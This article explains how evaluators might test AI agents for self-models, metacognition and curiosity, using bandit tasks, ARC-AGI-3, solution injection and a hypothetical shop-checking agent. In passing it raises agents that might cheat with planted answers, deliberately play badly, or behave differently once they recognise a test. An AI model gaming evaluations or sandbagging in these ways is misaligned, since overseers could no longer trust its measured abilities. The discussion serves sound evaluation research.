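An evaluator could address both problems by leaving information that anyone would expect a colleague to use. Suppose the invoice agent often misreads dates from one supplier, which writes the day before the month. The evaluator adds a file called "supplier_dates" that explains the format. In other runs, the folder contains a file of equal length called "office_parking", or a file of finished answers, with or without a statement that the agent may use it. The table shows which files different agents would open.

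| File in the folder | Agent that avoids cheating | Agent that misses relevant information | Agent that opens everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished answers, no permission | No | No | Yes |
| Finished answers, with permission | Yes | No | Yes |
| Note on supplier dates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Note on office parking | No | No | Yes |

The evaluator should also check whether the agent makes fewer date errors after opening the note, since it could open the note and ignore the contents.

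Solution injection tests whether an agent notices that something is worth investigating, which a curious agent also has to do. But an agent that passes might not be curious, because the note in the file helps it do its job. A test for curiosity itself would have to replace the note with something the agent could learn from but that couldn't improve its results.

Engländer and colleagues recorded agents' actions but not their predictions. An agent that has read AppWorld's help page could correctly predict what the solution command would return and still never call it. Amayuelas and colleagues cite the study to support their claim that tool-using agents don't measurably improve their predictions from what they observe, but it is better evidence that agents don't act on what they have seen.

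### Choosing between slot machines

Psychologists and computer scientists often study exploration with a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown average payouts and tries to win as much as possible. The player exploits by choosing the machine that has paid best so far, and explores by trying another to learn more about it.

*DORA Explorer* (2026) uses machines that pay either 1 or 0 and scores players by their regret, the amount they can expect to lose by not always playing the best machine:

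regret = *T* × *μ*\* − expected sum of the chosen machines' average payouts

Here *T* is the number of choices and *μ*\* is the best machine's average payout. Suppose one machine pays 1 point 60% of the time and the other does so 40% of the time. A greedy player tries each once, then always plays the one with the higher average so far. There is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance that the better machine pays nothing on its trial and the worse one pays 1 point. The player then never returns to the better machine, because its average stays at zero while the other's stays above zero. Over the next 100 choices, the player can expect to earn 100 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 20 fewer points than it would on the better machine.

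Language models often make this mistake. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that most of them default to greedy choices, although models such as GPT-4 have performed better with some prompts. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compares a prompt that states only the general objective with one that tells the model to explore. Given only the objective, models often settled early on a worse machine, which suggests that they didn't work out for themselves that they needed to explore. These results also come from older models.

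Training can change how a model plays. *When Greedy Wins* describes models that learned bandit tasks from expert examples or by reinforcement learning, and those trained by reinforcement learning did better on new kinds of bandit. But a high score wouldn't show that a model is curious. UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard method for comparison, adds a bonus to each machine's average that is larger for machines it has tried less. This short formula explores very effectively, and it is designed to win more points.

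#### One choice or six

The horizon task helps separate the reasons for exploring by varying how long information stays useful. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) uses a version in which the player chooses between two machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. One machine pays an average of 40 or 60 points, and the other's average is 4 to 30 points higher or lower. For the first four turns, the player follows instructions on which machine to play, and in some games sees one machine once and the other three times. The player then makes either one free choice or six. Researchers compare the first free choice in one-choice and six-choice games because the player has the same information at that point in both.

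A simplified example shows why the number of choices matters. Suppose machine A always pays 52 points. Machine B also pays a fixed amount, but the player knows only that it is equally likely to be 40 or 60.

| Strategy | Expected points with one choice | Expected points with six choices |
|---|---|---|
| Always play A | 52 | 312 |
| Try B, then play the better machine | 50 | 330 |

A player who cares only about points should therefore play A when there is one choice and try B when there are six. If an agent tries the less familiar machine more often in long games, it is probably considering how useful the information will be later. This isn't curiosity, because the information helps the agent score more points.

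The short game is more informative about curiosity. A player who tries B there gives up 2 points on average and learns B's payout too late to use it. Either curiosity or a taste for gambling could explain this choice. The tester can separate the two by hiding the payout after the last choice, because only a gambler would then still have a reason to prefer B.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) applies the horizon task to Llama models and to Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. It measures how well the models predict what people chose, which a model could do well without exploring at all. It also has the models play the game themselves. That comes closer to testing exploration, but a model trained on human choices may explore more in long games only because people do.

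### Choosing experiments to find a hidden rule

In a bandit task, the same choice earns points and provides information, so it is hard to tell which the agent wanted. If the agent instead runs experiments to discover a hidden rule, it can gather information without earning anything until the end, and the tester can compare its choices with those of an ideal learner.

Mastermind is a simple example. The player tries to find a secret code of coloured pegs, and after each guess learns how many pegs are right in both colour and position and how many are right in colour regardless of position. With two pegs and three colours, there are nine possible codes. A guess of red-red leaves an average of 3.7 codes that fit the answer, while red-green leaves 2.6, so an ideal learner would guess red-green. A tester can compare each of an agent's guesses with the best one available given the answers so far.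 A random player would often guess worse than this, even if it eventually found the code.

Elmoznino and colleagues used Mastermind to test their method of computing curiosity rewards from the predictions of an in-context learner. They trained small networks to choose guesses without any reward for finding the code. They then measured how much probability the learner assigned to the true code after seeing the answers to those guesses. They compared these results with those from random guesses and from a network trained directly on this score.

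They compared three curiosity rewards: surprise, learning progress, and the improvement in the learner's predictions of all later answers. They proved that for independent experiments like these, learning progress overestimates the true information gain, on average, and the improvement in later predictions underestimates it, on average.

All three rewards worked about as well as training on the score itself. Elmoznino and colleagues then added noise. In each game, they picked one colour that wasn't in the code, and whenever a guess contained it, the program replaced that peg with a random colour before working out the answer. The network rewarded for surprise did worse than random guessing, while the networks with the other two rewards still did well. The result was similar in Alchemy, a game in which the player learns how potions change stones.

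A third task was to map an unknown surface by measuring it at different points. Measurements were precise in some squares and noisy in others, in a checkerboard pattern. The network rewarded for surprise learned to measure the noisy squares. As training went on, its reward rose but its measurements became less useful for predicting the surface.

These networks chose experiments for what could be learned from them, because the better rewards depended only on that. But the results come from small models trained for each game, and they don't show that language-model agents choose experiments this way. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large language models' predictions are often poorly calibrated compared with an ideal learner's. Their method also becomes less reliable when a network's experiments differ greatly from the random ones the learner saw in training, and a good explorer will tend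 to choose such experiments.

### Curious questions and questionnaires

Researchers also look for curiosity in the questions that models ask people. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025), a model receives a statement, such as one about the social rituals at football matches in Brazil, and annotators record whether its reply contains at least one question that seeks information. A reply that asks about popular traditions counts. Expressing interest without asking a question is not enough, so a reply that begins "I'm intrigued" and then describes the chanting and dancing does not count.

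*What Would You Ask When You First Saw $a^2+b^2=c^2$?* (2024) reports that language models were already good at asking relevant and coherent questions about statements like the one in its title. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) distinguishes curious questions from other questions that models ask in conversation. Its study with people found that a model's reflective and exploratory questions could encourage them to stay curious. This benefits users whether or not the model wanted to know the answers.

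A model usually loses nothing by asking a question in conversation, and it may have learned that users like to be asked. As with the warning codes, a tester could deduct points for each question or give the answer in advance. If the model still asks about something it has just been told, the question was probably a conversational habit.

A curiosity questionnaire has the weaknesses of other self-reports, so it is useful only alongside a measure of behaviour. The evaluator could ask the invoice agent how many points it would give up to see a supplier's warning codes, its delivery codes or random session numbers, then measure how many it gives up in separate conversations. The agent's answers would be more specific predictions than a statement such as "I enjoy learning new things". The generic-subject control applies here too, because the agent might give the same numbers when asked how many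 points AI agents in general would give up.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of exploration for AI agents is a set of puzzle games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games that come with no instructions or stated objective. The agent has to act, observe what changes, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. Each game takes place on a 64 × 64 grid, and later levels combine its rules in harder ways. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The organisers keep the rest private so that developers can't prepare their models for them.

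The scoring rewards agents that need few actions. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for a game with *L* levels:

score = sum of *l* × min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²) over the completed levels / (1 + 2 + … + *L*)

Here *l* is the level number, *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the agent took. The score is also capped at the weighted share of levels the agent completed. Suppose an agent completes the first two levels of a three-level game. It takes 20 actions on level 1, where the human baseline is 10, and matches the baseline on level 2. Its score is (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1)/6 = 37.5%.

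When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Scores have risen quickly since.

| Model | Date | Official or Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
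| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the scaffold that connects a model to the games. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI ran the model again with settings that kept the reasoning and summarised older text instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

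Astra's two scores come from a similar difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves its reasoning between requests. Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum with the Standard harness, and above 98% at both settings with the Provider Adapter harness. Much of the gap between the harnesses therefore probably reflects how well Astra could retain what it had learned, rather than how willing it was to explore.

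#### Efficient exploration for a goal

Astra's results are strong evidence that it can explore an unfamiliar environment well. ARC Prize reports that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and used them to plan. An agent acting at random would use far too many actions to get that score. Astra's behaviour in these games is therefore hard to reconcile with Amayuelas and colleagues' claim that current agents explore at random.

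But the benchmark gives an agent a reason to learn only what it needs to win. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 actions. An agent that also finishes in 10 gets full credit, but if it spends 5 more actions on an object unrelated to the goal, its credit falls to (10/15)², or 44%. An agent that explored for the sake of learning would often score lower than one that ignored everything irrelevant to the goal.

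The scoring used to penalize long searches less. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview of the benchmark that ranked agents by completed levels and used the number of actions only to break ties. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a game, so it could make progress by trying almost everything. Neither kind of scoring measures curiosity, because aimless search had little effect on an agent's rank in the preview, while the later scoring penalizes any search that doesn't help the agent win.

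An agent can also do well because it already knows what to expect. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. In one puzzle with common mechanics, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. It scored below the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, but the test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's lead on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger reasoning, which lets it explore more independently, and both explanations could be partly right.

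Human knowledge built into a harness can also raise the score, which is why the hidden games matter so much. ARC Prize built as much human knowledge as possible into one harness, and it scored 95.3% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

A small change would turn these games into a test of curiosity. After the last level, the tester could give the agent 30 actions that don't affect its score, in a room with three new objects. One object follows a rule the agent has already learned, one follows a new rule, and one changes at random. The tester would tell the agent that no more levels will follow, so nothing it learns can help it win. An agent that explored only to win would have no reason to touch the objects. A curious agent should try both objects whose behavior is unfamiliar, then spend most of its actions on the one with the new rule until it has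 learned that rule. The tester would also need to ask for a prediction before each action, because the game's record of actions doesn't show whether the agent was learning.

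## What an evaluation suite would have to contain

An agent can pass almost any single test for a self-model, metacognition or curiosity without having the trait it is meant to detect. An evaluator therefore needs a set of tests, each ruling out an explanation that the others leave open. Existing benchmarks supply some of these tests.

### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues), a plan for comparing AI systems with people across the whole range of mental abilities. It lists ten abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition.

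An evaluator gives the system many different tasks for each ability and keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile shows what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each ability.

Metacognition has three parts in this framework. The first is knowledge of one's abilities, limits and habits, which is close to what a self-model contains. The second is monitoring, which includes noticing errors and judging how well one has learned something, and the third is control, which means using that information. Curiosity isn't one of the ten abilities. The nearest entry is choosing what to study, for instance by dropping material one already knows well. An agent that seeks learning progress would also drop that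 material. But curiosity is a tendency, and Burnell and colleagues leave tendencies to other work.

They acknowledge large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. To help fill them, the company held a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. According to the announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the company invited new tests of those four abilities and of executive functions between 17 March and 16 April. The prizes totalled $200,000, with two of $10,000 for each of the five abilities and four of $25,000 for the best entries overall.

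One of the winners for executive functions was Turn Bench, a set of simple strategy games that zxsimon describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player can gather resources or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, Claude Haiku seemed to monitor its own play without controlling it. It spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then wrote that it had to finish what it had started, and kept building.

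A test of metacognition needs controls as well as human baselines. A model could outperform 90% of people at judging its own accuracy just by knowing which questions are hard for language models in general. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system can do, not how it does it, so an evaluator who wants to know what produces a high score has to add tests for that.

### Earlier tests of self-knowledge

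*Self-Awareness*, a proposal written at OpenAI in July 2022 and published later, distinguishes knowing about a model from acting on that knowledge. It describes a hypothetical system called OracleBot that knows a lot about OracleBot, but only in the way it knows about any other model. If OracleBot learns that OracleBot should complete a certain prompt with a certain word, it can repeat this fact when asked, but it doesn't complete the prompt that way.

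In the proposal's test for this, developers add statements to the training data about how each of several named models should complete certain prompts. They never show the model those prompts followed by the completions assigned to it. At the end of training, they give the model the prompts and check whether it produces those completions. A model that can recite the statements but doesn't follow them has accurate information about itself that doesn't influence its behaviour.

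The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues released in 2024, has more than 13,000 questions on related abilities. They test whether a model can recognise its own text, predict its own behaviour, tell a test from real use, and follow instructions that depend on which model it is. Claude 3 Opus did best of the 16 models tested, but newer models have since replaced all of them. Some questions are about facts that a developer could teach the model about itself, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model would notice if the fact changed.

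In *From Imitation to Introspection*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark for what they call self-consciousness, which they define as making information available for decisions and reports, and monitoring one's own computations. They divide it into ten concepts, including situational awareness, belief, self-reflection, deception and "known unknowns". They tested ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concluded that the models were at an early stage of self-consciousness.

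The definitions are careful, but the questions come from existing datasets and don't always fit them. In one "known unknowns" question, Vanessa and her friends earned a point for every 9 pounds of paper they recycled. The model is given the weights and has to work out how long the recycling took. Nobody could answer this, because the question contains no information about time. Choosing "I do not know" shows that a model understands the question, but not that it can tell what it in particular doesn't know.

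The test of deception has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues define deception as intentionally making someone believe a false statement that the deceiver doesn't believe. They test for it with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that answers wrongly may simply have learned the misconception.

The table compares these two benchmarks with five from earlier sections.

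| Benchmark | Capacity | Type of evidence | Controls | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness Dataset | Self-model | Answers about the model, predictions, recognition of its own text | Chance level; people's scores on some tasks | A change to the model, to see whether its answers follow |
| Self-consciousness benchmark | Ten concepts, some metacognitive | Multiple-choice answers, activations | Comparison of ten models | Questions that are hard for one model in particular |
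| Nine prediction tasks (Zeng and colleagues) | Self-model | Predictions compared with behaviour | Dummy predictor on seven tasks | A decision that depends on the prediction |
| Metacognitive Monitoring Battery | Metacognition | Keeping or withdrawing answers | Right answers compared with wrong ones | A cost for keeping a wrong answer |
| Delegate Game | Metacognition | Passing questions to a teammate | Surface difficulty of the question | Other models' results on the same questions |
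| Solution injection | Noticing useful information | Opening or running a file | The same file under another name | Information that can't help with the task |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Efficient exploration | Number of actions used | Hidden games, human baseline | Something to learn that doesn't help to win |

### Twelve tests

A suite can apply the four requirements for a working capacity to each of the three capacities.

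| | Self-model | Metacognition | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Compare the error rates the agent predicts for different tasks with its measured rates | Check how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | Have it rank sources by how much it expects to learn, then measure how much each improves its predictions |
| **Updating** | Replace a tool without telling it and count the tasks until its predictions fit again | Blur some of its input and check that its confidence falls for those items only | Teach it the rule behind one source and check that the source drops in its ranking |
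| **Influence** | Let it ask for limited help, with its self-model intact, deleted and scrambled | Let it bet on its answers at different stakes | Offer two options with equal rewards, one of which would teach it more |
| **Control** | Ask about AI agents in general, and give it another agent's self-model | Use other models' confidence to predict its errors | Add a source that is just as new but random |

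The updating tests require the evaluator to interfere with the agent, which a fixed list of questions can't do. In *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2025) argue that researchers should study agents as scientists study other things that behave, by observing what the agents do, interfering with them and interpreting what changes.

Bets are useful because they can reveal a numerical confidence without asking for one. zxsimon suggested betting games after concluding that a stated confidence may have no effect on what a model does next. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and declining to answer earns nothing. If the agent's probability of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

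*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

which is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The agent should therefore answer if it is more than 50% sure when *L* is 1, more than 75% sure when *L* is 3, and more than 90% sure when *L* is 9. If it answers a question when *L* is 3 but declines when *L* is 9, its confidence is between 75% and 90%, and the evaluator can check whether it is right about that often on such questions.

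This calculation assumes that the agent wants as many points as possible and doesn't mind risk. To check, the evaluator can offer bets on dice, where both sides know the odds. If the agent also turns down good bets on dice, it is avoiding risk, so its refusals to answer are weaker evidence of doubt.

A contest at Stanford University could supply better outside predictors for the metacognition control than other models' stated confidence. Entrants to AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which is open until 30 November 2026, submit programs that predict whether a given AI system answered a question correctly. The organisers score the predictions for each system separately by their squared error (the Brier score), using responses they have never released. If such a program predicted an agent's errors as well as the agent does, the agent's confidence would be no evidence of privileged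 access.

### How many trials

Suppose an agent chooses the more informative of two options in 60 of 100 trials. An agent with no preference would get a result at least this far from 50, in either direction, about 5.7% of the time. If the agent chooses the more informative option in 120 of 200 trials, the rate is still 60%, but an agent with no preference would get a result at least this uneven only about 0.6% of the time.

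Too few trials can also lead an evaluator to report "no curiosity" when the agent has a real preference. If the agent has a 60% chance of choosing the informative option on each trial, and the evaluator accepts only results that chance would produce in fewer than 5% of tests, 100 trials would detect the preference about 46% of the time and 200 trials about 79%.

These figures assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the evaluator writes 20 situations and runs each 10 times, for 200 trials. If an agent tends to make the same choice whenever it sees the same situation, the repeats add less information. With a correlation of 0.2 between repeats, the 200 trials are equivalent to 200/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 71, independent ones. Adding new situations therefore helps more than repeating the same ones.

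Repeated runs are still useful for measuring reliability. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of doing so ten times in a row. Google DeepMind launched a reliability benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, on 24 November 2026. It has 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*) and checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). For each test, a suite could report both the success rate on a single run and the chance of succeeding on every run, since an agent that usually consults its self-model may still ignore it when it matters.

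If an evaluator runs twelve tests on an agent that has none of the three capacities, and each test has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance which results would count as a pass, and repeat any surprising pass with new items.

### Testing the model or the whole agent

An agent whose scaffold stores its error rates may have a working self-model even if the language model inside it knows nothing about its own errors. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and a test of the model alone may not show how the system will behave in use. Burnell and colleagues accept the awkward consequence that better software around the same model makes the system count as more intelligent, as if a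 person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

Tools can also change what a test measures. If an agent can search the internet, a history quiz no longer tests its memory. Similarly, an agent that can read its own test results from a log may predict its errors perfectly without monitoring anything as it works.

Testing should start with the whole agent, because that is what people will use. The evaluator can then replace the model but keep the scaffold, and replace the scaffold but keep the model, to find out which part provides the capacity. If the agent's predictions stay accurate with a new model in the same scaffold, the next model will probably benefit from that scaffold too. If they become inaccurate, the owner will have to test again after every model upgrade.

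### Leaks, training and recognised tests

A model that saw the test items during training can pass without having the capacity being tested. One way to prevent this is to create the items after training. The K Prize, a contest for AI systems that write code, starts collecting test problems only after the deadline for entries (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*).

Keeping the items secret is less reliable if developers can submit entries repeatedly. ARC Prize (2024) received 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams in one year's contest. If a contest scores every entry on the same hidden problems, developers can keep whatever changes raise the score and gradually fit their systems to those problems without seeing them.

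New items don't help if developers train an agent on the form of the test. An agent that has practised thousands of choices between a coded page and a random one may learn to pick the coded page regardless of how much it could learn from reading it. The suite therefore needs some tests whose form is also new. For example, if an agent has practised choosing between commands, the evaluator could test its curiosity in a map with unexplored rooms.

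An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. A good self-model could make this more likely, since telling a test from real use is one of the abilities tested in the Situational Awareness Dataset. zxsimon wondered whether models that did badly at Turn Bench were trying their best or deliberately playing badly. The evaluator can place tests inside ordinary work and compare the results with the agent's logs from real use. If the agent asks for help with difficult invoices in the test but not in similar cases in the logs, the test result doesn't reflect how it normally behaves.

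### Wording, harness and tests made for people

Earlier results varied widely with the prompt and harness. zxsimon treats any score as a product of what the model can do and how well the prompt brings it out, and suggests testing with many prompts and reporting the range. An evaluator could choose, say, ten wordings and two harnesses before seeing any results. If an agent passes with nine of the wordings, the capacity is fairly robust. If it passes with only one, the evaluator should report which one, because users may not phrase their requests that way.

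Tests designed for people may not be valid for a machine. In one study of human curiosity, people showed how much they wanted to know an answer by waiting for it. Waiting takes up a person's time, but a language model doesn't run between requests, so waiting doesn't show how much it wants the answer. An evaluator has to make the agent give up something that matters in its task, such as points or some of a limited number of actions.

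Memory questions designed for people have the same weakness. A person who studies a list of words today and predicts how many she will remember tomorrow has to judge her own forgetting. An agent that still has the list in its context tomorrow hasn't forgotten anything, so it can predict a perfect score without knowing anything about its memory. The test becomes meaningful if the scaffold removes the list and keeps only the agent's notes.

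Burden argues that evaluation is ultimately for prediction, so even a well-designed test needs evidence that its results predict later behaviour. For this suite, the evaluator could record several agents' results and then follow them at work for a month. If the self-model tests are predictive, agents that passed them should ask for help more selectively than those that failed. zxsimon admits that Turn Bench has no evidence of this kind yet.

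### A hypothetical agent goes through the suite

Suppose a company sells an agent that checks online shops for faults. The agent and its results are invented. Its scaffold has a file called "self_model", which lists the share of faults the agent finds on each kind of page, and a module called "curiosity", which scores unvisited pages to help choose which one the agent opens next. No part of the scaffold is called "metacognition", but the agent marks some of its fault reports as doubtful.

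#### The self_model file

The evaluator puts one fault on each of 300 pages, 100 of each kind, and also tests five similar agents.

| Kind of page | Rate in the file | Measured rate | Average of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms | 90% | 91% | 78% |
| Payment | 80% | 78% | 90% |
| Layout | 60% | 62% | 88% |

The file is accurate and specific to this agent, because the others are much better at layout and worse at forms. The evaluator then lets the agent send 100 of the pages to a person who finds every fault. Without help, the agent would miss 9 + 22 + 38 = 69 faults. It would miss 31 if it sent all the layout pages, and an average of 46 if it chose pages at random.

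The agent misses 45 with the file, 47 when the evaluator deletes the file, and 46 when the evaluator scrambles the rates. So the file makes no difference, because according to the logs, the scaffold loads it only to write a monthly report for customers.

Finally, the evaluator secretly replaces the agent's screenshot tool with one that produces blurred images. The measured rate for layout falls to 35%. After the agent receives corrections on another 100 layout pages, the file shows 37%. The file updates correctly, but the agent never uses it to make a decision.

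#### The curiosity module

The agent can open either of two pages that are equally useful for its job. One lists new product codes on each visit, all following a rule the agent hasn't learned, and the other is one it already knows. The agent opens the page with the codes in 120 of 200 trials. When the evaluator disables the module, it does so in 101 of 200, so the module influences the agent's choices.

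Next, the evaluator teaches another copy of the agent the rule. This copy predicts every new code correctly, but it still opens the page in 118 of 200 trials. When the choice is between codes with an unknown rule and random numbers, the original agent chooses the random numbers in 103 of 200 trials, even after 50 visits to each page. Both results occur because the module's program counts the strings of characters on a page that are new to the agent. It therefore gives a high score to anything new, whether or not the agent can learn from it.

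#### The doubtful reports

In English-language shops, 40% of the reports that the agent marks as doubtful are wrong, compared with 5% of the others. Its marks predict its errors better than the other five agents' marks do. When the evaluator blurs some screenshots, the agent marks more of the reports based on them as doubtful, but no more of the others. When the penalty for false reports rises, it withdraws many of the reports it marked as doubtful and few of the others.

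The agent has working metacognition in English-language shops, although its developers never called any part of it that. In Japanese-language shops, 30% of the reports it marks are wrong, and so are 30% of those it doesn't mark.

### From results to conclusions

The results for each capacity form a pattern that an evaluator can match to a conclusion.

| Accurate? | Updates? | Influences behaviour? | Passes the control? | Conclusion |
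|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No, or only through its name | No | A label only |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Accurate but unused, like the self_model file |
| No | No | Yes | No | Used but inaccurate, like the curiosity module |
| Yes, at first | No | Yes | Yes, at first | Useful until something changes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Useful general knowledge, not specific to this agent |
| In some settings | In the same settings | In the same settings | In the same settings | Functioning within a narrow range, like the doubtful marks |

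"Only through its name" covers an agent that responds to the heading "self-model" rather than the text below it. The row about general knowledge applies to self-models and metacognition. An agent that fails the control for curiosity is usually seeking something other than learning, such as novelty.

The table should give the uncertainty of each pass or fail. If the shop-checking agent had chosen the product codes in 60 of 100 trials, the evaluator should have entered "unclear" for influence and run more trials.

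A single score would hide the differences between these patterns. If the evaluator gave one point for each requirement, the self_model file and a self-model that was useful until something changed would both get three out of four. But an owner would fix the first by loading the file at the right moment and the second by measuring the agent's abilities again.

The same thing can happen with different measures of one capacity. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry for the metacognition part of Google DeepMind's contest, combines several measures into one score for each of seven models. Its own results page gives Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 almost the same combined score, 0.48 and 0.46. But on one of the measures, called Sakshi, R1 gets 40%, close to the highest result, and Gemini gets 12%, the lowest of the seven.
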